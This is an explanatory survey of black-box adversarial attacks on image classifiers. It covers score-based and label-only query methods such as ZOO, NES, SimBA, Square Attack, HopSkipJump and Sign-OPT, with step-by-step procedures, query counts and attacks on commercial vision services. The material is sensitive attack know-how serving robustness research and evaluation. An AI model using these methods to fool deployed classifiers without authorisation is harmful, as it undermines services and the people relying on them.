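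## Attacks that query the model's scores

An attacker who relies on a substitute model can't be sure that a given image will fool the target. If the target returns its class scores, the attacker doesn't need a substitute and can use the returned probabilities to calculate how each change to the image affects the target's loss. Some attacks use these measurements to estimate the gradient, while others try random changes and keep the ones that help.

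### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The slope of the loss in one coordinate is roughly the difference between two nearby values of the loss, divided by the distance between them:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ, y) − L(x − h·eᵢ, y)) / 2h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This finite-difference method takes two queries per coordinate, and its error shrinks in proportion to h². A one-sided version compares each changed input with the original. It is less accurate but takes only one query per coordinate, plus one for the original.

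Inception v3 takes 299×299 colour images, which contain 268,203 values. The two-sided formula needs two queries per value, so estimating a full gradient takes 536,406 queries, whereas a white-box attacker gets the gradient from one backward pass. The attacker also can't make the step size h arbitrarily small, because scores have limited precision. If a service rounds its scores to whole percentages, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the reported scores the same.

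The same formula works along any direction v:

slope along v ≈ (L(x + h·v, y) − L(x − h·v, y)) / 2h

Multiplying this slope by v gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and averaging over many random directions improves it. The linear classifier used earlier has weights (2, −1, 3, −2). Along (½, ½, ½, ½) its score has a slope of 1, so the estimate is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has two of the four signs right. Along (½, −½, ½, −½) the slope is 4, so the estimate is (2, −2, 2, −2). Their sum is (2.5, −1.5, 2.5, −1.5), which has every sign right and a cosine of 0.97 with the true gradient. The two estimates took four queries instead of eight. They worked this well because the second direction happens to lie close to the gradient, which a random direction in a space with thousands of coordinates almost never does.

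An attack can often succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave the one-step attack FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of coordinates and random signs for the rest. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. With ε = 0.05, more than 60% of ImageNet images were still misclassified.

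### One coordinate at a time: ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on estimated slopes. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. Like the original, the attack minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus c times a margin loss. The original margin loss uses the network's scores before their conversion into probabilities, which a black-box attacker doesn't see, so Chen and colleagues used logarithms of the probabilities instead:

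f(x) = max(ln p_y(x) − highest ln p among the other classes, −κ)

They found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. Suppose the runner-up's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the top class's probability falls by the same amount. The difference between the two probabilities falls by only about 0.002, but the difference between their logarithms falls by 2.3, so the attacker can see the progress.

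The attacker picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes, updates those coordinates and picks another 128, rather than estimating the whole gradient before each update. For large images, Chen and colleagues searched for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarged it to fit. They increased its resolution as the attack went on and sampled more often from regions where the pixels had already changed most.

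On MNIST and CIFAR-10, every untargeted attack succeeded. The perturbations were almost as short as the white-box attack's, with average ℓ2 lengths of 1.50 compared with 1.48 on MNIST and 0.20 compared with 0.18 on CIFAR-10. Attacks through a trained substitute succeeded at most 41% of the time on MNIST and 76% on CIFAR-10.

ImageNet was much harder to attack. On 150 images, the attack fooled Inception v3 88.9% of the time with an average perturbation length of 1.20, while the white-box attack always succeeded with an average of 0.37. Chen and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,500 rounds, or 192,000 slopes. At two queries per slope, that is 384,000 queries per image. They also made the network label a bagel as a grand piano, first succeeding after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. This figure isn't typical, because they deliberately picked a difficult image and an unlikely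 target.

### Averaging random directions: NES

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient along random directions. Their method is a simple form of natural evolution strategies (NES). In the general method, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes it, the optimiser draws a batch of points from a probability distribution, evaluates them and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. Ilyas and colleagues kept the width of the distribution fixed and moved only its centre, which amounts to finite differences along random directions:

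ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) × the sum over j = 1, …, m of uⱼ · (P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ))

P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, σ replaces h, and each uⱼ is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. The attacker then takes a PGD step using the signs of ĝ. With 50 queries per estimate, each step uses 25 directions. That is far too few to determine the gradient of an image, but each step draws 25 new directions, so the errors partly cancel across steps.

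Ilyas and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and ε = 0.05. It made Inception v3 give the target label 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. They say it needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. They didn't compare it directly with ZOO, because ZOO minimises the perturbation's ℓ2 length and runs for a fixed number of rounds.

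An attacker can also average over images. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, looked for a single perturbation that works on any image. They tried each random direction on a batch of different images, so they never queried one image more than twice. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the resulting perturbation produced a chosen label for more than 66% of images. To use only one query per image, they replaced the gradient estimate with an evolution strategy that only ranks candidate perturbations, and the rate was just over 20%. The total number of queries can still be large, but the attack avoids the many near-identical queries that a defender would notice.

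### Reusing earlier estimates: the bandit attack

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, a standard method for estimating unknown numbers from too few measurements. Least squares is optimal in a certain sense when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the gradient, so a better attack has to use such knowledge.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found two kinds. The gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine of about 0.9, yet NES starts each estimate from nothing. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes. The bandit attack uses the first of these facts by carrying a running estimate v from step to step:

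1. Draw a random direction u and query the target at two points, one a short way along v + δu and the other a short way along v − δu.
2. Shift v towards u if the first point has the higher loss and away from u if the second does, in proportion to the difference.
3. Take a PGD step using v as the gradient.
4. Keep v and repeat.

The bandit attack is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the action they chose. It takes two queries for each update to the image, whereas the NES attack in the same experiments used 100 under the ℓ∞ norm and 10 under ℓ2. Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the attacker stores one value of the gradient estimate v for each 6×6 tile, which makes the search space smaller.

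The researchers tested both ideas on 10,000 ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, NES failed on 22.2% of images against Inception v3. Reusing estimates lowered this to 11.6%, and adding tiles lowered it to 4.6%. The average number of queries was 1,735 for NES, 1,781 with reuse and 1,117 with both. These averages understate the reduction in queries because they cover only successful attacks, and the better attacks also succeed on difficult images that need many queries. On the images where NES succeeded, the averages were 1,735 for NES, 1,214 with reuse and 703 with both.

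Under ℓ2 against VGG-16, however, the full bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES, and the two needed almost the same number of queries on the images that NES solved. The settings came from a search on Inception v3, which may explain the difference.

### Random search without a gradient: SimBA

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides score-based attacks into the same four parts: a starting point, a query, a rule for generating the next change and a check on whether to accept it. ZOO, NES and the bandit attack focus on generating a good change, while random search generates changes with little calculation and relies on the check.

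The simplest example is SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker chooses a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, such as individual pixels, and takes them in random order. For each direction, the attacker adds a step of fixed size and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the step, and moves on to the next direction if that doesn't help either. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average.

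On the linear classifier, SimBA finds the same perturbation as FGSM. The score starts at 0.3, and each step is 0.05. If the attacker tries the coordinates in the order first, fourth, second, third, the score falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.1. Two coordinates need a second query because adding the step raises the score, so the attack takes six queries after the initial one on the original input. The attacker learns only the sign of each slope and uses it immediately.

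Because the directions are perpendicular, the perturbation's ℓ2 length after T accepted steps of size s is s√T, so 400 steps of 0.2 give a length of 4. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same length.

Guo and colleagues also tried the low-frequency patterns of the discrete cosine transform, a way of writing an image as a sum of waves. In 98% of these directions, either adding or subtracting the step lowered the probability of the true class, compared with 73% for single pixel values. On 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 took a median of 944 queries with pixels and 582 with low-frequency patterns. But the smaller set of directions doesn't always contain an adversarial example, and in targeted attacks the low-frequency version succeeded on 96.5% of images, compared with 100% for the pixel version.

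### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, changed whole patches of the image at once. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows:

1. Change every pixel value by +ε or −ε, in vertical stripes with random signs.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. Inside the square, set the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε at random.
4. Query the target. Keep the new square if it lowers the true class's lead over the others, and restore the old values if it doesn't.
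5. Repeat, making the square smaller as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

SimBA's perturbation starts at zero and grows, while Square Attack uses nearly the whole budget from the start and only rearranges it. This makes sense under ℓ∞, since the best perturbation for a linear model moves every coordinate by the full ε, which leaves only the signs to search over. The ℓ2 version moves part of the budget from one region to another, so the perturbation's total length stays close to the limit.

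Square patches suit convolutional networks because a convolutional layer's filters combine neighboring pixels. Each filter is a small grid of weights, for instance 3×3, that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. If the nine weights are equal, changing all nine pixels by +ε has nine times the effect of changing one, while changing each by +ε or −ε at random typically has only three times the effect because most of the changes cancel. A filter with weights of mixed sign responds less to a uniform patch, but it can still respond at the patch's edges.

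A square also contains more complete filter positions than other rectangles of the same area. An 8×8 square contains 36 positions for a 3×3 filter, a 4×16 rectangle contains 28, and a 2×32 strip contains none. The large squares used early in the attack affect many filter outputs with a single query, and the smaller ones used later refine the result.

On several ImageNet networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries for untargeted attacks than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack, and it succeeded more often. Gradient masking doesn't stop Square Attack, because its search doesn't use local slopes. Masking can still stop attacks that estimate the gradient, since finite differences are also zero where the loss is flat. Square Attack's resistance to masking helps explain why it beat every gradient attack on one of the defences in Croce and Hein's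 tests of AutoAttack.

### Which query counts are comparable

The table gives ImageNet results from four experiments. Query counts are averages unless marked otherwise. Inception v3 takes 299×299 images and ResNet-50 takes 224×224 images. *Prior Convictions* used a fixed limit on perturbation size but doesn't list its value with the results.

| Experiment | Attack | Target | Queries | Success rate | Perturbation size |
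|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ZOO, untargeted | Inception v3 | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% | Average ℓ2 length 1.20 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | NES, targeted | Inception v3 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% | ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 |
| *Prior Convictions* | NES, untargeted | Inception v3 | 1,735 | 77.8% | ℓ∞, fixed limit |
| *Prior Convictions* | Bandit, untargeted | Inception v3 | 1,117 | 95.4% | ℓ∞, fixed limit |
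| *Prior Convictions* | NES, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 2,193 | 89.9% | ℓ2, fixed limit |
| *Prior Convictions* | Bandit, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 993 | 90.3% | ℓ2, fixed limit |
| Guo and colleagues | NES, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 28,174 | 85.4% | Average ℓ2 length 8.27 |
| Guo and colleagues | Bandit, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 5,251 | 80.5% | Average ℓ2 length 5.00 |
| Guo and colleagues | SimBA, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 1,665 | 98.6% | Average ℓ2 length 3.98 |
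| Guo and colleagues | SimBA, low-frequency, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 1,283 | 97.8% | Average ℓ2 length 3.06 |
| Guo and colleagues | NES, targeted | ResNet-50 | 20,614 | 98.7% | Average ℓ2 length 11.39 |
| Guo and colleagues | SimBA, targeted | ResNet-50 | 7,899 | 100% | Average ℓ2 length 9.53 |

Only rows with the same experiment, target, norm and goal are directly comparable. For example, the untargeted NES attack on a ResNet-50 averaged 2,193 queries in *Prior Convictions* but 28,174 in Guo and colleagues' experiment. *Prior Convictions* stopped every attack at 10,000 queries, which keeps the average low, and chose its settings through a systematic search. Guo and colleagues ran NES and the bandit attack with their default settings and let them continue for much longer.

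Guo and colleagues' NES results also look odd. NES needed more queries to cause any error than to produce a chosen label, and it succeeded less often, even though every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Its settings probably didn't suit the untargeted task, so SimBA's seventeenfold advantage in queries there is likely overstated. In targeted attacks, SimBA needed about 2.6 times fewer queries, with shorter perturbations and a slightly higher success rate, so it still seems to be the better attack.

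One attack's average query count shouldn't be compared with another's median. A few difficult images account for many of the queries, which is why SimBA's average of 1,665 is far above its median of 944.

### The BlackboxBench ranking and recent variants

Testing attacks under the same conditions avoids some of these problems. Zheng and colleagues implemented 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks from 2017 to 2023 in one code base and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. MCG came first among the score-based attacks. Like PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack, it also draws on substitute models, and this group used queries and perturbation size more efficiently than the other score-based attacks.

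MCG's attacker also has substitute models, which Suya and colleagues had found can save most of the queries by themselves, so this ranking doesn't show that MCG searches better than Square Attack or SimBA. The ranking is still good practical guidance for an attacker who can get suitable substitutes, but for an attacker without them, only the methods that don't need any are worth comparing.

Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and that every kind of query-based attack needed more queries for images far from the decision boundary. Because the table includes older networks, it may understate how many queries score-based attacks need against newer models.

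Recent papers still build on the simple methods. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which uses adversarial perturbations to protect private images, starts from SimBA's random changes but applies them to blocks of neighbouring pixels to use fewer queries. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls SimBA a strong baseline for black-box attacks, and *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) applies SimBA's low-frequency version to a newer type of network.

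### When the target returns only the top scores

Commercial services often return scores for only a few classes. This hardly affects an untargeted attacker, because the original label stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. SimBA uses only that label's probability, so it works even if the service returns a single score. An attack that uses a margin loss also requires the score of the second-ranked class.

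A targeted attacker has a more serious problem. The chosen class usually isn't on the list for the original image, so small changes to the image reveal nothing about its score. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from the other end:

1. Take an image of the target class and clip it so that every pixel is within 0.5 of the original image.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target class's score with NES and take a step that raises it. If the class drops off the list, try a shorter step.
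3. Reduce the permitted distance from the original slightly, as long as the class stays on the list.
4. Repeat until the distance is down to ε and the target class is at the top.

In the hardest case, the service returns only the top class and its probability. The attack then succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, compared with 99.2% and 11,550 when the attacker saw every score. Both tests used the same target classifier, the same budget of ε = 0.05 and the same method of choosing images and target classes, so the missing scores raised the median number of queries about fourfold.

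They also used this attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The service returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that didn't add up to 1, and they had no complete list of its classes. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looked like the original group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1. They demonstrated this on one image and didn't measure a success rate.

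Guo and colleagues later attacked the same service with SimBA on 50 images. They counted an attack as successful if it removed all three original top labels, and used the highest remaining score among those three as the loss. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries. A label-only attack with the same number of queries succeeded on 25%, even though the researchers allowed it perturbations as long as the longest in any successful SimBA run.

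## Attacks that query only the predicted label

Some services return only a label, without scores. The finite differences behind many score-based attacks then fail, because a small change to an input almost never changes its label. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the loss computed from labels alone as a step function, flat except for a jump at the decision boundary. For example, the linear classifier used earlier has weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and gives the input (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9) a score of 0.3. If an attacker moves each coordinate up or down by 0.03, the label stays "positive" in all 16 combinations.

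The attacker therefore learns something only near the boundary, where two similar inputs get different labels. Most label-only attacks start with an input that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and then shrink the difference. The attacker has a working adversarial example from the start, so papers usually report the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries.

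### Finding the boundary by binary search

The attacker can use binary search to find the decision boundary between the original input and a misclassified one. Each query tests the midpoint between the two endpoints. If the model misclassifies the midpoint, the midpoint replaces the misclassified endpoint. Otherwise, it replaces the correctly classified one. Each query halves the interval, so narrowing it from length D to length τ takes log₂(D/τ) queries, rounded up. If the misclassified input starts at an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the original, finding the boundary to within 0.01 takes 12 queries, and to within 0.001 takes 16.

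Suppose the attacker of the linear classifier starts from (0, 1, 0, 1), which is "negative" and 1.14 away from the original. The attacker runs a binary search along the line from the original to this point. The points 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the way along are negative, the point at 1/16 is positive, and the point at 3/32 is negative. These five queries give an adversarial example at a distance of 0.107. The line crosses the boundary at 0.104, so further halving would barely reduce the distance. But the nearest boundary point is only 0.071 away. Binary search needs few queries to find the boundary along one line, and an attack uses most of its queries to look for a line that crosses the boundary closer to the original.

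### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective label-only attack on deep networks that classify natural images. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk:

1. Start from an image of random pixels that the model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, from an image of the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and query the result.
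3. If it is still adversarial, move slightly towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new point if it is adversarial. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
5. Adjust the two step sizes and repeat.

If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the random steps should land on the adversarial side. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer than half do and lengthens it otherwise. It adjusts the step towards the original input in a similar way and has converged when that step shrinks to zero.

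The final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, their median ℓ2 length was about 15% greater than DeepFool's and a third less than the Carlini–Wagner attack's at its default settings. In a targeted test on VGG-19, it was about 32% greater than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, whereas DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues point out that the perturbation becomes almost invisible long before convergence.

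Defensive distillation made FGSM fail completely, but the Boundary Attack, which never uses a gradient, still succeeded against distilled networks. Its perturbations were 8% longer on distilled networks than on ordinary ones for MNIST, and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which is true only for MNIST.

They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top label. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most perturbations had a mean squared change of 0.001 to 0.01, compared with about 0.0000001 on the ImageNet networks, so they were at least 100 times as long. Some left visible noise.

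### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every rejected step, although a rejection also tells the attacker something about the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use rejected and accepted points alike to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round of their ℓ2 attack has three stages:

1. **Binary search:** move from the current adversarial example towards the original until just before the label changes back.
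2. **Gradient direction:** from that point, query B probes a short distance away in random directions u₁, …, u_B. Record φ = 1 for each probe that is adversarial and φ = −1 for each that isn't, and combine them as shown below.
3. **Step:** move in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong class. In round t, the first step tried is the current distance from the original divided by √t. Halve it until the result is adversarial.

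The estimate in the second stage is

ĝ = (1 / (B − 1)) × the sum over b = 1, …, B of (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

where φ̄ is the average of the φ values. Binary search stops slightly on the adversarial side, so more than half of the probes tend to be adversarial, and subtracting the average reduces the resulting noise. The step in the third stage increases the distance from the original, but the next binary search then follows a different line back and usually reaches the boundary at a closer point.

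In the previous section, weighting the directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½) by the linear classifier's slopes, 1 and 4, gave an estimate whose cosine with the gradient was 0.97. An attacker who sees only labels can learn that both slopes are positive, but not their sizes. Weighting the directions equally gives (1, 0, 1, 0), whose cosine with the gradient is 0.83.

HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in the first round and 100√t in round t. Its default precision for a 224×224 image requires 26 queries per binary search, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

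The attack's designers compared it with the Boundary Attack and OPT (explained below), using 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations.

| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
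| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

A perturbation of length 2.30 typically changes each value by 1.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and one of length 10.95 by about 7. HopSkipJump's targeted perturbation after 20,000 queries was longer than its untargeted one after 1,000. The targeted attack has a harder goal, and because it starts from an arbitrary image of the chosen class, it may end in a poor local minimum.

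The ℓ∞ version showed a similar gap. The median untargeted perturbation was 0.017 (about 4/255) after 5,000 queries, while the targeted median was still 0.091 (about 23/255) after 20,000. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say 10,000 to 15,000 queries are enough to match white-box attacks on ImageNet, but they compare their untargeted attack with targeted white-box attacks, which makes the match look better than it is.

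### Searching for the nearest boundary: OPT and Sign-OPT

HopSkipJump moves a point along the boundary. OPT, the attack of Cheng, Le and colleagues, searches over directions from the original image instead. For each direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance to the nearest adversarial example along it:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

A targeted attacker replaces the condition with f(…) = y*. A small change in direction usually changes the distance g only slightly, so g is normally continuous even though the label isn't, and the attacker can minimise it with the methods of score-based attacks. To measure g along a new direction, OPT queries evenly spaced points until the label changes, then uses binary search between the last two. Later measurements start from the previous distance, since the boundary will be nearby. OPT estimates the gradient of g from 20 random directions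 at a time, each of which needs its own binary search.

OPT does not need the classifier's gradient, so it also works on gradient-boosted decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Cheng, Le and colleagues found barely visible perturbations for such a model within 30,000 queries.

On ImageNet, OPT reached an average ℓ2 perturbation length of 4.71 after 127,086 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,407. In the HopSkipJump experiment, however, the Boundary Attack found shorter perturbations than OPT at 20,000 queries. The Boundary Attack's average length was 3.77 after 260,797 queries in the OPT experiment, but its median was 2.71 after 20,000 in the HopSkipJump experiment. Both experiments used a ResNet-50. Differences in images, software, starting points and the use of an average or a median can evidently affect the results more than a thirteenfold difference in queries.

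*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) removed most of OPT's binary searches. The attacker alters the current direction θ slightly and queries a single point in the new direction, at the current boundary distance. If the model misclassifies the point, the boundary is nearer in the new direction; otherwise it is further away. The attacker repeats this for many random alterations, multiplies each by the sign of the change in boundary distance, and moves θ against their sum.

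On the linear classifier, the binary search above followed the direction (−1, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and found the boundary at a distance of 0.104. At the same distance along (−1, 0.5, −0.4, 0.1), the score is −0.04, so the point is already past the boundary. The attacker therefore learns from one query that the new direction is better, but would need another binary search to find its boundary at 0.092.

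Signs alone give a surprisingly good estimate. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculated the cosine γ between the Sign-OPT estimate and the true gradient of g when the q random directions are perpendicular to each other:

average of γ² = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

With 200 directions on a 224×224 colour image, this gives a cosine of about 0.029. The exact slopes along the same directions would give about 0.036. Using only the signs therefore achieves 80% of the cosine that exact slopes would, and each sign takes one query, while each exact slope takes tens. Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

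### RayS and the corners of the ℓ∞ budget

Like Square Attack, the label-only attack *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only over the signs of an ℓ∞ perturbation, and it does so without estimating a gradient. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RayS starts with every sign set to +1, splits the list of signs into two blocks and flips the signs in one block at a time. It keeps a flip if the decision boundary is nearer in the new direction, then halves the blocks and repeats.

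On the linear classifier, the starting direction (+, +, +, +) raises the score and never reaches the boundary. Flipping either half doesn't help, because the effects of the four coordinates cancel out. Flipping only the first coordinate gives (−, +, +, +), which reaches the boundary at 0.15. Flipping the third as well gives (−, +, −, +), which reaches it at 0.0375. No other flip brings the boundary closer, and the attacker has now found the signs of all four slopes from labels alone. The result is the FGSM perturbation at the smallest budget that reaches the boundary.

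Chen and Gu also recommend RayS as a check on defences that look robust under gradient attacks. On some recent defences, robust accuracy was up to 28 points lower under RayS than under PGD. However, RayS was designed only for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks.

### Adding substitute models and momentum

Ma and colleagues combined Sign-OPT with substitute models. The attacker can't differentiate g, the distance to the boundary along a given direction, on a substitute because g is computed by binary search, which has no derivative. The attacker instead finds the substitute's boundary along the current direction and computes the gradient of a margin loss there, which points the same way as the gradient of g or exactly opposite. Their Prior-OPT attack then precisely measures the slope of the target's g along this gradient. It also combines the random directions into one, using the sign of the slope along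 each, and measures the slope along the combined direction.

For one substitute, their formula implies an improvement over Sign-OPT when the cosine between the substitute's gradient and the target's is above about √(2/πd). On a 224×224 image this threshold is 0.002, the average for a random direction, so even a poor substitute should help slightly. If the substitute's cosine is 0.1 and the attack uses 200 directions in total, the estimate's cosine with the target's gradient rises from 0.029 to about 0.10.

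Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, changed how the attacker uses the estimates by applying a form of Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard momentum method. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction that accumulates earlier updates, mixes it with the current direction and estimates the gradient at the mixture. PARS-OPT adds substitute gradients, and versions marked "-S" draw their random directions at a low resolution of 56×56 pixels. Xu and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the error of an idealised version shrinks like 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is convex, which may not hold for a neural network's boundary.

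The table shows the average ℓ2 perturbation length for each attack in tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, against the convolutional network Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. QEBA, from 2020, is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller set of directions.

| Attack | Substitutes | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
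|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| QEBA | 0 | 3.66 | 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |

Xu and colleagues say that their method surpasses 13 state-of-the-art attacks. Their table supports this for the variants taken together, but not for momentum alone. In the untargeted test on Inception-v4, plain ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Drawing directions at low resolution shortened ARS-OPT's perturbations in that test by more than half. The best untargeted results use two substitute models, and QEBA did best on Inception-v4 among attacks that use none. The targeted tests are stronger evidence for the method, because ARS-OPT-S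 did best on both networks among attacks without substitute models.

Ma and colleagues claim a significant improvement over 11 attacks, but their results also depend on the attack's goal and the substitute models. Against a vision transformer, untargeted Prior-OPT reached 5.20 after 10,000 queries with a ResNet-50 as its only substitute, while Sign-OPT reached 4.57 with no substitute. Adding ConViT as a second substitute, which is closer in design to the target, lowered Prior-OPT's figure to 3.61.

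Targeted Prior-OPT did worse than HopSkipJump on the same transformer from 5,000 queries on. With one substitute, it reached 11.07 after 20,000 queries, against 8.92 for HopSkipJump, and adding a second substitute made it worse. A simpler variant that uses only the sign of each substitute's slope did better, reaching 7.54 with two substitutes. This fits the earlier finding that targeted examples transfer poorly between models.

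### Attacks for small query budgets

Other recent attacks are designed to succeed within a few hundred or a few thousand queries. *ADBA* (2024) keeps RayS's blocks but compares two flipped directions at the same distance, so it doesn't need to measure the exact distance to the boundary in either direction. If exactly one direction is adversarial at that distance, ADBA keeps that direction. On six ImageNet models, the paper reports fewer queries and higher success rates than four earlier attacks.

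Liu, Zhang and colleagues improve the starting direction and the blocks. They compute how strongly each frequency appears in the original image and generate a starting pattern from this without queries. They then flip signs in regions that follow the pattern instead of in equal blocks, which often mix values that should move in opposite directions, as both halves did in the linear example. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially when few queries are allowed.

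One of their theorems covers a search over random sign lists, which is much cruder than their attack. For an even chance of finding a list whose cosine with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image is at least 0.1, their bound gives about 15 trillion lists. A normal approximation gives roughly 47 million, so the bound is very loose, but both numbers are too large to be practical. The theorem mainly shows why an attack needs structure such as blocks. It doesn't guarantee success within a few hundred queries.

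An added difficulty in targeted ℓ∞ attacks is that most sign directions never reach the chosen class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) choose a direction by taking the signs of the difference between the original and an image of the target class. This discards the sizes of the differences, so a line in that direction no longer passes through the target image and may miss its class. They tested how often the line reached that class, using 5,000 originals per dataset and 200 points along each line.

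| Dataset | Signs from an image of another class | Signs from an image of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

GuidedRay creates varied candidate directions by altering or mixing images of the target class, checks each with one query and passes a successful one to RayS's search. If tries were independent, an ImageNet attacker would need about 10 directions from target-class images to find one that works, compared with about 190 from other images. The real number is probably higher because a single query can miss a direction that works at another distance. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay had the highest success rate among the attacks they compared at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries on all three datasets. The attacker needs at least one correctly classified image of the target class but no substitute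 model.

### How far the number of queries has fallen

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump found a smaller untargeted perturbation with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, which is at least a fourfold reduction in queries. The reduction was the same for targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, HopSkipJump fooled a ResNet within 8/255 on about 70% of images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000, about twenty times as many.

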